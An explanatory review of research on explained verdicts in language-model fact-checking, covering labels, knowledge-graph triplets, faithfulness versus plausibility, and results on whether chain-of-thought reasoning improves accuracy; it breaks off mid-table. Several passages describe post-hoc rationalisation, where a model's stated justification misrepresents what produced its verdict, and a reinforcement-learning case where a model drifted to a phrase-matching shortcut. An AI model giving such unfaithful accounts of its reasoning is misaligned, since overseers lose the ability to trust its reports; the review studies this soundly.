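# Explanations in language-model fact-checking: whether they improve accuracy and whether they show how the verdict was reached

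## What is an explained verdict, and what is it supposed to do?

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether claims are true. Organisations such as PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, do this by hand, and a single claim can take a professional several hours or even days. Researchers have tried to speed up the work by dividing it into steps that a program can carry out. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) lists three: picking out claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, and claim verification, which means judging the claim against that evidence. Verification produces a verdict, a label such as "supported" or "refuted". It may also produce a justification, the stated reasons for the label. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) treats the justification as a fourth step, which only "explainable" fact-checking includes.

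An explained verdict is a label with reasons for it. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can write both in one reply. Researchers call the reasons a self-explanation when the same model also writes the answer.

### Labels and scores

Much of the field took its labels from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote the claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia sentences. In a separate round, annotators who had not seen the original sentence marked each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that supported or refuted the claim.

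Guo and colleagues recommend the word "supported", which is weaker than "true", because most systems never assess the evidence itself. If the encyclopedia a system uses as evidence contains a mistake, the system can correctly call a false claim supported.

Accuracy is the share of claims on which the system's label matches the annotators' label. Random guessing scores about 33% with three labels and 50% with two, so figures from datasets with different label sets are not directly comparable. FEVER also has a stricter score, which counts a "supported" or "refuted" verdict only if the system returns the right evidence too. The simple system that Thorne and colleagues built in 2018 scored 50.91% on labels alone and 31.87% with the evidence requirement. Those scores are now only of historical interest, but the 19-point gap is an early sign that a system can get the label right without finding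 the evidence that justifies it. Part of the gap may also come from cases where the system returned valid sentences that the annotators had missed. When experts searched all of Wikipedia for evidence on a sample of the claims, with no suggested time limit, the ordinary annotations covered only 72.36% of the evidence they found.

### Triplets, and a claim that is half right

Evidence can come from prose or from a knowledge graph, which is a database of facts about entities (people, places, organisations, things) and the relations between them. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* (2026) names Freebase, DBpedia and Wikidata as examples. Each fact is a triplet (many papers say "triple") of the form (subject, relation, object). In a drawing of the graph, each entity is a point and each triplet is an arrow from one point to another.

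Take the claim "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes and was born in Paris", and suppose that the evidence consists of these triplets:

- (Marie Curie, award received, Nobel Prize in Physics)
- (Marie Curie, award received, Nobel Prize in Chemistry)
- (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw)

The claim has two parts, that Curie won two Nobel Prizes and that she was born in Paris. It is true only if both parts are true, so under the usual labels, evidence against the birthplace is enough to refute the whole claim, however well the prize triplets support the first part. Some datasets have finer labels for degrees of truthfulness, as journalists do, and with those the claim might be rated something like "half true".

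*FactKG* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of about 108,000 English claims to check against DBpedia, has the same rule. A conjunction counts as supported only when every corresponding triplet exists in the graph. The other claim types are one-hop claims, which need a single triplet; multi-hop claims, which need a chain of them ("AIDAstella was built by a company in Papenburg"); existence claims, which leave one end of a triplet unspecified ("Meyer Werft had a parent company"); and negations.

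The Warsaw triplet does not mention Paris, so it refutes the claim of a Paris birth only with a further premise, that a person has only one place of birth. In symbols, if born(*x*, *y*) and born(*x*, *z*), then *y* = *z*. Warsaw and Paris are different cities, so being born in one excludes being born in the other. The award relation has no such rule, so winning the physics prize is no evidence against winning the chemistry prize.

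Thorne and colleagues ran into this problem with the claim "Shakira is Canadian". A sentence describing her as a Colombian singer looks like a refutation, but they told annotators to choose "not enough info" because people can hold two citizenships. The one-birthplace rule also has to allow for one place lying inside another. A triplet giving Poland as Curie's birthplace would not contradict Warsaw. Kim and colleagues had the same difficulty when they made refuted claims by swapping one entity for another. Changing "The White House is in Washington, D.C." to "The White House is in America" leaves the claim true. Two graduate students checked 1,000 of the altered claims, and both judged 99.4% of them to be refuted, so the problem is rare in their dataset, FactKG. This may be partly because the replacement had to be more than four steps away in the graph from every entity in the original claim.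 Paris, where Curie studied and worked, would probably have failed that condition. Such near misses may well be harder to catch than the distant swaps in FactKG.

Without the Warsaw triplet, the graph would hold no birthplace for Curie, and nothing in it would contradict Paris. Knowledge graphs are incomplete, so a missing triplet by itself refutes nothing, and the right label for the whole claim would be "not enough info". FactKG has no such label, so a system that fails to find the Paris triplet can only choose "refuted". Treating a missing triplet as a refutation will often be rewarded on FactKG, and a model that learned to do so there would carry the habit into settings where it is a mistake.

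### What an explanation can look like

The most familiar form of explanation is free text, such as "Refuted. Curie did win two Nobel Prizes, but she was born in Warsaw, not Paris." A second form cites passages, such as the sentence from her Wikipedia article that gives her birthplace. The third lists triplets, in this case only the one that contains Warsaw.

These forms differ in how much of the argument they show. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification* (Kotonya and Toni, 2024) sorts explanations by structure. A free-form explanation is just a sequence of statements. A deductive explanation also marks which statement leads to which. In the paper's example, daffodils are perennials and perennials live for at least two years, so a daffodil can live for more than two years. The step from "at least two" to "more than two" is a little loose, which is easier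 to notice when the steps are laid out. An argumentative explanation adds relations of support and attack between arguments, so it can include reasons against the verdict as well as for it.

Written as a deduction, the Curie explanation first states that Curie was born in Warsaw, then that a person has only one birthplace. A bare triplet leaves out the second step. Readers supply it without noticing, but Guo and colleagues say a justification should state the assumptions and commonsense facts involved and show how the evidence leads to the verdict. For this reason, they call a display of the retrieved evidence "a rather weak baseline". Triplets state facts precisely, which may be all a reader needs for a one-hop claim, but they usually omit a premise when used to explain a refutation.

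### The same triplet as claim, evidence and justification

The triplet (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw) can have three roles in a fact-checking experiment, and results about one role do not apply to the others.

A triplet can be the claim being checked, because knowledge graphs contain errors and a system may have to decide whether a triplet belongs in the graph. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* does this by having a model turn the triplet into a sentence and then scoring the two together between 0 and 1. The prompt in *Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026) instructs a language model to gather evidence with tools, then answer "Correct" or "Incorrect" and add a detailed free-text explanation.

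The explanation can be evidence that the system either receives with an English claim or retrieves itself. In FactKG, the training claims come with the relevant triplets from DBpedia. For the test claims, the system gets only a list of entities and has to find the triplets itself, as *Fact or Fiction?* (2024) describes.

A triplet can also be the justification, which the model writes. In that case, it may not have come from a graph. In a claim-only condition, where the model sees the claim but no evidence, it can still write a well-formed triplet from what it learned in training, and that triplet may be wrong.

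Kim and colleagues found that a system with access to graph evidence did better on FactKG than baselines without it. Because the graph supplied the triplets, this result doesn't show whether a model checks claims better when it has to write its own.

### Convincing, supported, faithful

An explanation can be good in three separate ways.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines a plausible explanation as one that is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding". Plausibility depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may persuade a layperson even though a doctor would see the flaw in it.

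Evidence support is whether the cited evidence justifies the verdict. For a "supported" verdict, the cited text should entail the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the text is true. For a "refuted" verdict the text should contradict it. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, measure the first half of this with a ratio:

WSP = (number of "supports" verdicts whose cited text entails the claim) ÷ (number of all "supports" verdicts)

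WSP stands for Warranted Supports Proportion. A separate language model, trained to detect entailment, judges whether each cited passage establishes the claim. On 1,000 FEVER claims, Gemma2-9B, a small open model from 2024, reached 88.7% accuracy when asked directly for a verdict and a cited passage. Its WSP was 49.7%, so by this measure about half of its "supports" verdicts rested on text that did not establish the claim. The automatic judge makes errors, although it agreed well with human evidence annotations, and larger models may cite better. The ratio covers only "supports" verdicts, so it would not include a correct answer to the Curie claim. People also give correct verdicts without enough evidence. When Thorne and colleagues reviewed 227 of their own annotated claims, only 4 had the wrong label, and most of the errors they found were correct labels with insufficient evidence.

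Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what produced the model's verdict. We learn about the model from a faithful explanation, but not directly about Marie Curie. Guo and colleagues point out that a justification can be faithful even when the verdict is wrong, if it accurately describes the bad reasoning that led to the verdict.

Each property can hold without the other two. In each case below, suppose that the model has the three triplets and returns "refuted", and that we somehow know what caused the verdict.

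| Explanation the model gives | What caused the verdict | Property that holds |
|---|---|---|
| "She was born in Kraków, where her father taught physics." | A habit of rejecting claims with "and" in them | Plausibility, for a reader who does not know her life |
| (Q7186, P19, Q270), the Warsaw triplet in Wikidata's numeric codes | The same habit | Evidence support |
| "Claims that join two facts with 'and' are usually false." | The same habit | Faithfulness |

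The table leaves out the combination that causes the most trouble. A model could write "Refuted: she was born in Warsaw, not Paris" and cite the Warsaw triplet, while the habit about "and" still decides the verdict. The verdict is correct, the evidence supports it, and the reader is convinced, but the account of how the model reached it is false. This is post-hoc rationalisation, which means reaching an answer on one basis and then writing a different justification for it. Neither an accuracy score nor a check of the citation will reveal it. Finding it takes an experiment on the model, such as changing the triplet to Paris and seeing whether the verdict changes.

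Fact-checking papers often use "faithful" for evidence support, which makes the distinction harder to follow. Dey and Collomosse describe one body of work as concerned with the "faithfulness of generated text", meaning whether the text agrees with its sources. They also mention research that seeks "faithful citation" by examining a model's internal workings, which is much closer to the other meaning, showing how the verdict was reached. Kotonya and Toni (2024) use the term in a third way, calling an argumentative explanation "dialectically faithful" if the strength of its arguments matches the model's confidence. When a paper reports a gain in faithfulness, readers therefore need to check what was measured. A measure that compares cited text with a claim tests evidence support, and a model can score high on it even if it ignored the text.

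### The two claims made for explanations

Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2024), in *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking*, write that fact-checking systems need justifications for "effectiveness and trustworthiness". This combines two different claims, that justifications make a system more effective and that they make it more trustworthy.

One claim is that explanations improve verdicts. An early paper, *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), trained a system to produce verdicts and explanations jointly and found that it checked facts better than when the two tasks were trained separately. This result is about training and doesn't show whether a finished language model judges claims better when a prompt asks it for reasons. That depends partly on the order of the output, because a language model writes from left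 to right, so reasons can influence a verdict only if they come before it.

The other claim is that explanations reveal reasoning. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*, describe the explanation function as systems "providing reasons for their predictions", which could mean reasons why the claim is false or reasons why the system called it false. Kim and colleagues argue for triplets because text summaries leave the link between evidence and verdict unclear, whereas a graph can represent the reasoning as logical steps along its arrows. This helps readers who want to check the argument, but a path through the graph shows that someone could reach the verdict that way. It proves that the system did so only if the system computes its verdict from the path, as some logic-based systems do.

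The doubt is greater for self-explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a language model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about how it reached that answer. Their argument is based on how the models work, so it leaves open how often the explanations correctly describe the process anyway. It also doesn't address whether explanations make verdicts more accurate. A prompt that makes a model write down Curie's birthplace before giving a verdict might help it catch the error about Paris, even if the finished explanation omits much of what went into the decision.

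## Does writing out the reasoning make the verdict more accurate?

Writing down Curie's birthplace before the verdict helps a model only if it gets the birthplace right.

### Why the order matters

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and all the tokens so far.
Starting a reply with "Curie was born in Warsaw" therefore makes the verdict "refuted" more likely, while starting it with "Curie was born in Paris" makes "supported" more likely.

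Let *e* be an explanation, and let "claim" stand for the whole prompt, including any evidence. In an explanation-first reply, the probability of a verdict is

p(verdict | claim) = Σₑ p(*e* | claim) × p(verdict | claim, *e*)

The vertical bar means "given". For each explanation the model might write, the formula multiplies the probability of that explanation by the probability of the verdict given that explanation, then adds up the results. A single reply contains only one of these explanations, usually picked partly at random, so the same model can return "refuted" on one run and "supported" on the next.

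In a verdict-first reply, the probability of a particular verdict and explanation together is

p(verdict, *e* | claim) = p(verdict | claim) × p(*e* | claim, verdict)

The first factor doesn't contain *e*. The explanation comes too late to change the verdict, although the verdict can shape the explanation.

A model told to explain its verdict may give a different verdict from one told only to pick a label, even if the explanation comes second, because the instruction is already in the prompt. A prompt that asks for the verdict first is therefore a useful control. If it raises accuracy as much as an explanation-first prompt does, the gain probably came from the request rather than the explanation.

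Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 from 2024, complicate the comparison because they reason at length before replying, in text that users often can't see. Even if the reply starts with the verdict, the model has already written this reasoning. To measure how reasoning affects accuracy, an experimenter has to switch off or shorten the hidden reasoning, because reordering the visible reply doesn't remove it.

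### How the same prompt can help one model and hurt another

In an invented example, a model judges claims without seeing evidence, and its verdicts are right 75% of the time when it gives only a label. When it is prompted to write down the relevant facts first, its verdicts are right 92% of the time if those facts are correct, but only 30% of the time if they are wrong. The 30% is worse than a coin toss because a false "fact" usually supports the wrong label.

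If *r* is the share of claims for which the model recalls the facts correctly, then

accuracy = *r* × 0.92 + (1 − *r*) × 0.30

A model that recalls correctly 80% of the time reaches 79.6% accuracy (0.736 + 0.060), a gain of almost 5 points. A model that recalls correctly 60% of the time reaches 67.2% (0.552 + 0.120), a loss of almost 8 points. The break-even recall rate is about 73%.

The example gives both models the same direct accuracy, but a model with poor recall would probably also do worse when it answers directly. If its direct accuracy were 65%, 67.2% would be an improvement. Writing out the reasoning improves accuracy when the facts a model writes down are a better basis for the verdict than whatever it relies on when it answers directly.

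When the prompt includes evidence, the model can read the facts instead of recalling them, but writing out the reasoning can still help or hurt. The model has to find the right passage and compare it with the claim, and a misreading can carry through to the verdict. If the evidence is one clear sentence, a direct answer will usually be right already, so written steps add little. They are more likely to help when checking a claim takes several facts in sequence.

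### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The basic experiment is to run one model on the same claims with and without written reasoning. The evidence, the examples in the prompt and the scoring must also stay the same. If the experiment involves training, both versions need the same training claims.

Adding worked examples to a prompt can raise a model's score. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models and one specialised fact-checking model on 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks, supplying a document with each claim. It measured performance by macro-F1. F1 combines the share of claims given a label that deserve it with the share of claims deserving the label that get it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. With nine worked examples in the prompt, the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model,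 rose from 67.2 to 73.9, and GPT-4o's rose from 83.3 to 87.3. If an explanation prompt included worked examples and the direct prompt did not, the examples alone could produce a gain of that size.

Errors in the benchmark can also change the result. Seo and colleagues found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous claims in their collection. Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous claims moved MiniCheck, the specialised model, from second place to fifth. A gap of a point or two between prompts is small by comparison. Chance also matters, since an accuracy of 75% on 1,000 claims has a standard error of about 1.4 points, although comparing the two conditions claim by claim is more precise.

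Replies with no readable verdict are hard to score. If the experimenter counts them as wrong, the prompt that produces more of them loses points for its format, even if the reasoning was sound.

### Prompting for reasoning

Asking a model to reason step by step before it answers is called chain-of-thought prompting. The simplest test of it changes the prompt and leaves the model alone. Zheng and Lee (2025), in *Reasoning-CV*, report such a test for two models on three datasets: FEVEROUS, whose evidence includes tables as well as text from Wikipedia; HOVER, whose claims need two, three or four linked facts; and Healthver, which contains claims about COVID-19. The prompt supplied the right evidence for each claim. These were the scores:

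| Test set | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, with reasoning | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 90.34 | 87.06 | 91.64 | 90.80 |
| HOVER, two facts | 74.24 | 74.10 | 79.48 | 81.44 |
| HOVER, three facts | 67.21 | 67.29 | 75.83 | 76.32 |
| HOVER, four facts | 66.39 | 64.09 | 73.52 | 74.86 |
| Healthver, two labels | 71.72 | 62.19 | 67.87 | 70.26 |
| Healthver, three labels | 55.48 | 52.06 | 58.37 | 52.64 |
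| Average | 70.90 | 67.80 | 74.45 | 74.39 |

The smaller model did worse with reasoning on five of the six tests. GPT-4o's average was nearly the same with and without reasoning, but its scores on individual tests changed in both directions. Reasoning helped a little on all three HOVER tests, as one would expect for claims that combine several facts. It also helped on Healthver with two labels, but lowered the score by 5.7 points when the model had "not enough information" as a third option. The two-label version counts that third category as refuted, so GPT-4o may have lost points mainly by confusing claims that the evidence contradicts with claims that it doesn't settle. Without the three-label test, GPT-4o's average would rise from 77.7 to 78.7.

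This comparison does isolate the effect of asking for reasoning, although it used only one reasoning prompt per model. As in the invented example above, the stronger model was about as accurate with reasoning as without it, and the weaker model was less accurate.

A still smaller model also did worse when it wrote out its reasoning. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) prompted Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with 1 billion parameters, to decide whether a document supports a claim. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50. The model scored 55.7 when it answered directly and 51.4 with chain-of-thought prompting. Its direct answers were only slightly better than guessing, so its score had little room to fall. Rao and colleagues note that they tried only one prompt and one set of output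 settings.

The results are more mixed in Kumar, Mazumder and colleagues (2025), *Improving the fact-checking performance of language models*. They had five open models write down their understanding of a claim and its evidence, then asked for a verdict in a second prompt. In another version, they also asked for reasoning. On RAW-FC, a set of about 2,000 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, the extra reasoning lowered the score for four of the five models. Llama and Mistral had the largest drops, with Llama's macro-F1 falling from 0.62 to 0.49. On a second dataset, LIAR-RAW, no model's score changed by more than 0.03.

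The version without extra reasoning already included a written analysis, so this comparison measures the effect of adding more explanation. A better test of whether any written analysis helps is to compare the models' scores when given the raw evidence with their scores when given their own written understanding of it. On RAW-FC, the written understanding raised Llama's score from 0.54 to 0.62 and Mistral's from 0.53 to 0.58, while Qwen's and Gemma's each fell by 0.02. A short analysis may therefore help some models that do worse when asked for a longer one.

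### Training a model to reason

Training gives much larger gains than prompting, but it is harder to tell what causes them. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, meaning they trained the existing model further on examples of the task. To create the examples, they had GPT-4o-mini, a larger model, write step-by-step reasoning and a verdict for about 30,400 claims with documents. They kept the examples where its verdict matched the dataset's label, about 24,100 in total. They trained one version, ThinknCheck, to write reasoning and then a verdict. They trained a second version to give only the verdict, using the same starting model, data and training settings.

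ThinknCheck reached a balanced accuracy of 78.1 on about 29,300 test claims, while the verdict-only version scored 57.5. This 20.6-point gap is the strongest result here in favour of written reasoning. The comparison is fair in that both versions use the same model and claims, but there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect.

The verdict-only version is suspiciously weak. Training raised its score by less than 2 points over the original model's. On the same test, two systems that don't write out any reasoning were also scored: AlignScore, an older system about a third of its size, got 70.4, and MiniCheck, with 7 billion parameters, got 77.4. A small model can evidently learn this task from labels alone, so something about the training or the output settings probably held the verdict-only version back.

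One possible cause is that Rao and colleagues sampled each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A model that gives "yes" a 60% probability and "no" 40% will then answer "no" four times in ten, whereas always choosing the more likely answer would give "yes" every time. Sampling could hurt direct answers more than reasoned ones, because after writing a paragraph of argument, a model often gives one verdict nearly all the probability.

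The results on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, look even stranger. ThinknCheck scored 64.7 and the verdict-only version 21.7. A model that always says "yes" would get 50, and if every reply was a readable "yes" or "no", reversing all of the verdict-only model's answers would have produced 78.3. Unreadable replies or mismatched labels seem more likely causes of the low score than a lack of reasoning. MiniCheck scored exactly 50.0 in the same comparison, yet Seo and colleagues measured its macro-F1 at 89.8 on 89 SciFact claims. The differences in samples and measures can hardly explain such a gap. The SciFact scores look too unreliable to confirm that reasoning helps the model handle unfamiliar material, which is how Rao and colleagues interpret them.

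Learning to write out its reasoning didn't give ThinknCheck the ability to calculate, though written steps should help with arithmetic claims. Rao and colleagues turned school maths problems into 2,634 claims, half of them true. ThinknCheck got 52.2% right and the verdict-only version got 49.4%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

For each claim, the reasoning version trained on a passage written by a stronger model, while the control trained on a single label. This richer training could also account for part of the gain, even if the model wrote no reasoning when tested.

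Seo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 82,000 examples, each with two target replies: one with only the verdict, and one with reasoning followed by the verdict. The resulting model, ClearCheck, can answer either way, so the experiment compares verdicts with and without written reasoning from the same model.

ClearCheck's macro-F1 was 83.8 both with and without written reasoning. The difference was also small on harder claims. ClearCheck scored 84.3 with reasoning and 83.9 without on HOVER, and 67.9 with reasoning and 69.0 without on CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other complex evidence. Seo and colleagues trained two other models in the same way, one on less data and the other from a different starting model. When they wrote reasoning, one model's score rose by less than a point and the other's fell by less than a point.

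A version trained on the direct answers alone scored 80.9. The model trained on both kinds of reply scored about 3 points higher when it answered directly, without writing out any reasoning. With single training runs and 1,590 test claims, a 3-point difference isn't firm evidence, but it suggests that training on reasoning can help even where writing it out when giving the verdict adds nothing. A model might learn from worked arguments what to look for, then do much of the comparison without writing it down.

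Zheng and Lee told GPT-4o the correct label for each training claim and asked it to write reasoning that led there. After removing reasoning that still ended in the wrong label, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 50,000 examples. Its average on the tests in the table above rose to 77.77, compared with 67.80 when the same model was only prompted to reason. In a second stage, the model wrote an argument for every possible label on each claim, and they trained it to prefer the argument for the correct one. Two rounds of this raised the average to 82.07.

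That 14-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation, because the comparison is between a model trained on these datasets and one that was not. Training on labels alone can produce a gain of about the same size. When Seo and colleagues trained the similar Llama 3.1 8B on direct answers, its score on their benchmarks rose from 67.2 to 80.9.

GPT-4o was given the label before it wrote each training example, so the examples are arguments for a conclusion fixed in advance. Training on them may teach a model useful habits of comparison, but it also teaches the model to produce a convincing case, which may not reflect how it reaches its verdict.

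### Models that reason by default

Reasoning models do somewhat better than ordinary ones, mostly on the harder claims. In tests by Zheng and Lee, OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 77.02, compared with 74.45 for GPT-4o answering directly. o1-preview led by 6 points on HOVER claims that need four facts but trailed by about 2 points on FEVEROUS. These are different models, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the hidden reasoning.

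Seo and colleagues also made a closer comparison, between two open models and versions of them that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. Without worked examples in the prompt, the R1 version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 81.7 and the ordinary version 78.1. The R1 version of Qwen 2.5 32B scored 82.9 and the ordinary version 81.2. With worked examples, both R1 versions gained most on CoverBench, by 3.2 and 5.4 points. The ordinary models also wrote out reasons before their verdicts, so this comparison is between two styles of reasoning, and the differences may also reflect other changes from the extra training.

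Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or early 2025, and even the 2026 ThinknCheck study trained a small model from 2025. Losses that came from weak reasoning may well shrink or disappear with more capable models. The gains might too, if those models are already accurate when they answer directly.

### Where written reasoning goes wrong

A model can also get a fact right and then change it later in its reasoning. Zheng and Lee describe a case in which their fine-tuned model made a correct assertion in the second step, changed it in the fifth, and reached the wrong verdict. In another case, the claim had "many" where the evidence had "some". A human reader might accept the paraphrase, but the model treated the difference as a refutation.

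*Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of failure "reasoning drift", in which a model backs away from a line of reasoning that was accurate so far because it misinterprets some of the information it is given. In one example, the claim was that money sent home by Kenyans abroad had reached a record of over 400 billion shillings in 2021. One piece of evidence confirmed the figure, and another gave the total as 3,718 million US dollars, which is roughly the same amount. The model treated the two figures as contradictory and returned "conflicting" instead of "true".

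To estimate how common this is, Chungkham and colleagues took 100 claims from QuanTemp, a dataset of real claims involving numbers or dates. GPT-4o-mini marked each piece of reasoning for drift, and two people checked and corrected its marks, which were right only 69% of the time. After the corrections, the reasoning for about 34% of the claims showed drift.

Language models might have avoided these errors by answering directly, but the study can't show whether they would have, because every language model in it wrote out its reasoning. A model that answered directly could have made the same mistake with the dollar figure, with no written reasoning to reveal it. The 34% estimates how often reasoning of this kind goes wrong on difficult claims, not how many verdicts were wrong because of the reasoning.

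Drift can happen in a short explanation, so length alone is not the cause. But accuracy does vary with length. Rao and colleagues sorted ThinknCheck's replies into ten equal groups by the length of the reasoning and found the best balanced accuracy in the middle. With very short reasoning, the model accepted claims too readily, often when they merely shared words with the document. With very long reasoning, it rejected too many claims that the document supported. Rao and colleagues note that this doesn't prove length causes errors, since hard claims tend to produce long arguments. A fair test would set different length limits for the same claims.

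Having the model write several explanations, say ten, and taking the most common verdict reduces the role of luck in drawing a single explanation. The result should come close to the verdict with the highest probability in the explanation-first formula. This doesn't help if most of the likely explanations lead to the wrong verdict.

Chungkham and colleagues give an example in which a majority vote would pick the wrong verdict. The claim was about the contents of the Republican Party's 1956 platform. One piece of evidence quoted the 1928 platform, and in nine of ten attempts the model took this as a reason to answer "conflicting". The other attempt gave the correct answer, "true". Across the QuanTemp dataset, majority voting raised Llama 3.1 8B's macro-F1 only from 44.8 to 46.2, and it lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 47.3 to 45.1.

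Chungkham and colleagues got better results by training another model to score each attempt's explanation and verdict together, then using the verdict with the highest score. This raised Llama to 53.2 and GPT-4o-mini to 49.2. The scoring model learned from nearly 10,000 training claims with known verdicts, so it may have learned to match verdicts to claims as well as to recognize sound arguments. Scoring the claim and verdict without the explanation would have helped to separate these two effects.

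They also calculated the score of a perfect selector, which picks the right verdict whenever any of the ten attempts contains it. For Llama the score was 72.9, which they take as a sign that the model is often capable of suitable reasoning. But some of those attempts could have reached the right label by luck, since ten random guesses among three labels would include the right one about 98% of the time.

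Rewarding correct verdicts doesn't necessarily improve the reasoning either. Rao and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies and training reinforces the ones that earn a higher reward. They rewarded the right format and the right verdict, but not the quality of the argument. This lowered the balanced accuracy of ThinknCheck's starting model from 55.7 to 52.6. When they applied it after the training on written reasoning, the score fell from 78.1 to 74.2. The model still wrote reasoning before each verdict, but it had drifted towards a shortcut, answering "yes" whenever the claim reused phrases from the document.

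### Evidence, and explanations as input to another model

Many studies of explained fact-checking don't test the explanation. Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, ran four Llama 3 models on 17,856 PolitiFact claims. Each reply contained step-by-step reasoning, then a verdict, then a short explanation for the reader. The explanation came after the verdict, so of the two, only the reasoning could have influenced the verdict. But every reply included reasoning, so the study can't show what the reasoning contributed.

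The study does measure the effect of evidence. With five labels, Llama 3.3 70B was right 35.7% of the time without evidence and 40.5% with snippets from a web search. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved from 27.3% to 32.1%. Random guessing would score about 21%. If a system that searches for evidence and explains its verdicts is 5 points more accurate than one that does neither, the search alone could account for the gain.

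Even the scores without evidence may partly reflect memorization. The claims date from 2007 to January 2024, and the models' training data runs to December 2023, so it could include PolitiFact's own articles about many of the claims. Sahitaj and colleagues excluded fact-checking sites from the web search, but they could not control what was in the training data.

They also fine-tuned a much smaller classifier, with 395 million parameters, that outputs only a label. Given the evidence, its accuracy was 39.2%, close to that of the largest language model. This figure may be wrong, because the paper also reports a micro-F1 of 31.7% for the classifier, and the two measures should be equal when every claim gets exactly one label. If the accuracy is right, a system that writes no reasoning can nearly match a far larger one that reasons at length, provided the smaller system has training data.

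Explanations can also be used as input to a separate classifier. Kumar and colleagues had a large model sort the evidence for each claim into supporting and refuting sentences and write a justification for each side. They then trained small classifiers to predict the verdict from the claim and the two justifications. On RAW-FC, the best of these reached a macro-F1 of 0.88, while the best model trained on the raw evidence reached 0.66.

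The two scores come from different models, so they support explanations less strongly than they appear to. The small classifiers couldn't take the raw evidence, which was often too long for them, so the justifications also served as summaries short enough to fit. Kumar and colleagues trained their five larger models on both the raw evidence and the justifications, using two fine-tuning methods, which gives ten comparisons on each dataset with the model held fixed. On RAW-FC, the justifications lowered the score in nine of the ten. The exception was Llama with one of the two methods, which rose from 0.65 to 0.82. The results were more favourable on LIAR-RAW, where the justifications raised the score in six comparisons, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in two.

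When the larger models were given the justifications in a prompt, without further training, they did worse than with raw evidence. All five scored lower on RAW-FC, with Llama falling from 0.54 to 0.35. By contrast, a small trained classifier reached 0.88 with the same kind of text.

One explanation is that the classifier learned to recognise patterns in the justifications without judging the arguments. For one claim in LIAR-RAW labelled "pants on fire", PolitiFact's rating for ridiculous falsehoods, the justification in favour was mostly repetition and chatbot phrases offering further help. A classifier with enough labelled examples could learn that a justification in favour with little content usually means the claim is false. The justifications would then help it predict the verdict, whether or not writing them would have improved the verdict of the model that wrote them.

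## Do triplets make the verdict more accurate?

A triplet such as (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw) is about as short as an explanation can get. This leaves the model little room to drift off track, which can make longer reasoning less accurate.

The effect on accuracy depends on where the triplets come from. Triplets from a knowledge graph can supply facts that the model never learned. Triplets that a program extracts from an article add no facts to it, so they can help only by making the article's facts easier to use. Triplets that a model writes to justify its own verdict can change that verdict only if the model writes them first.

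### Triplets from a knowledge graph

Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026), in *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, tested two OpenAI models on 300 claims from FactKG, a dataset of claims to check against DBpedia. The prompt gave either the claim alone or the claim with the DBpedia triplets directly attached to its entities, about 37 per claim on average. GPT-4o-mini judged 71.67% of the claims correctly without the triplets and 84.33% with them. GPT-4.1-mini improved from 74.67% to 84.00%.

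To check whether luck could explain these gains, Upadhyay and colleagues used McNemar's exact test, which suits experiments that run the same claims under two conditions. The test uses only the claims that a model got right under one condition and wrong under the other. GPT-4o-mini had 88 such claims, of which it got 63 right only with the triplets and 25 right only without them. The difference of 38 claims, out of 300, is the gain of 12.67 points.

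If the triplets made no difference, each of the 88 claims would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 63 to 25 is

p = 2 × [C(88, 0) + C(88, 1) + … + C(88, 25)] ÷ 2⁸⁸ ≈ 0.00006

where C(88, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* claims out of 88. For GPT-4.1-mini, the split was 49 to 21, and the chance is about 0.001. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for either gain. The test can't show which difference between the two prompts produced them.

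The gains were very uneven across claim types. A claim can belong to more than one type, so the counts in this table add up to more than 300.

| Claim type | Claims | GPT-4o-mini, claim only | GPT-4o-mini, with triplets | GPT-4.1-mini, claim only | GPT-4.1-mini, with triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 70 | 57.14 | 91.43 | 65.71 | 88.57 |
| Negation | 92 | 66.30 | 76.09 | 70.65 | 82.61 |
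| Multi-hop | 89 | 67.42 | 77.53 | 73.03 | 73.03 |
| Conjunction | 99 | 86.87 | 84.85 | 82.83 | 87.88 |
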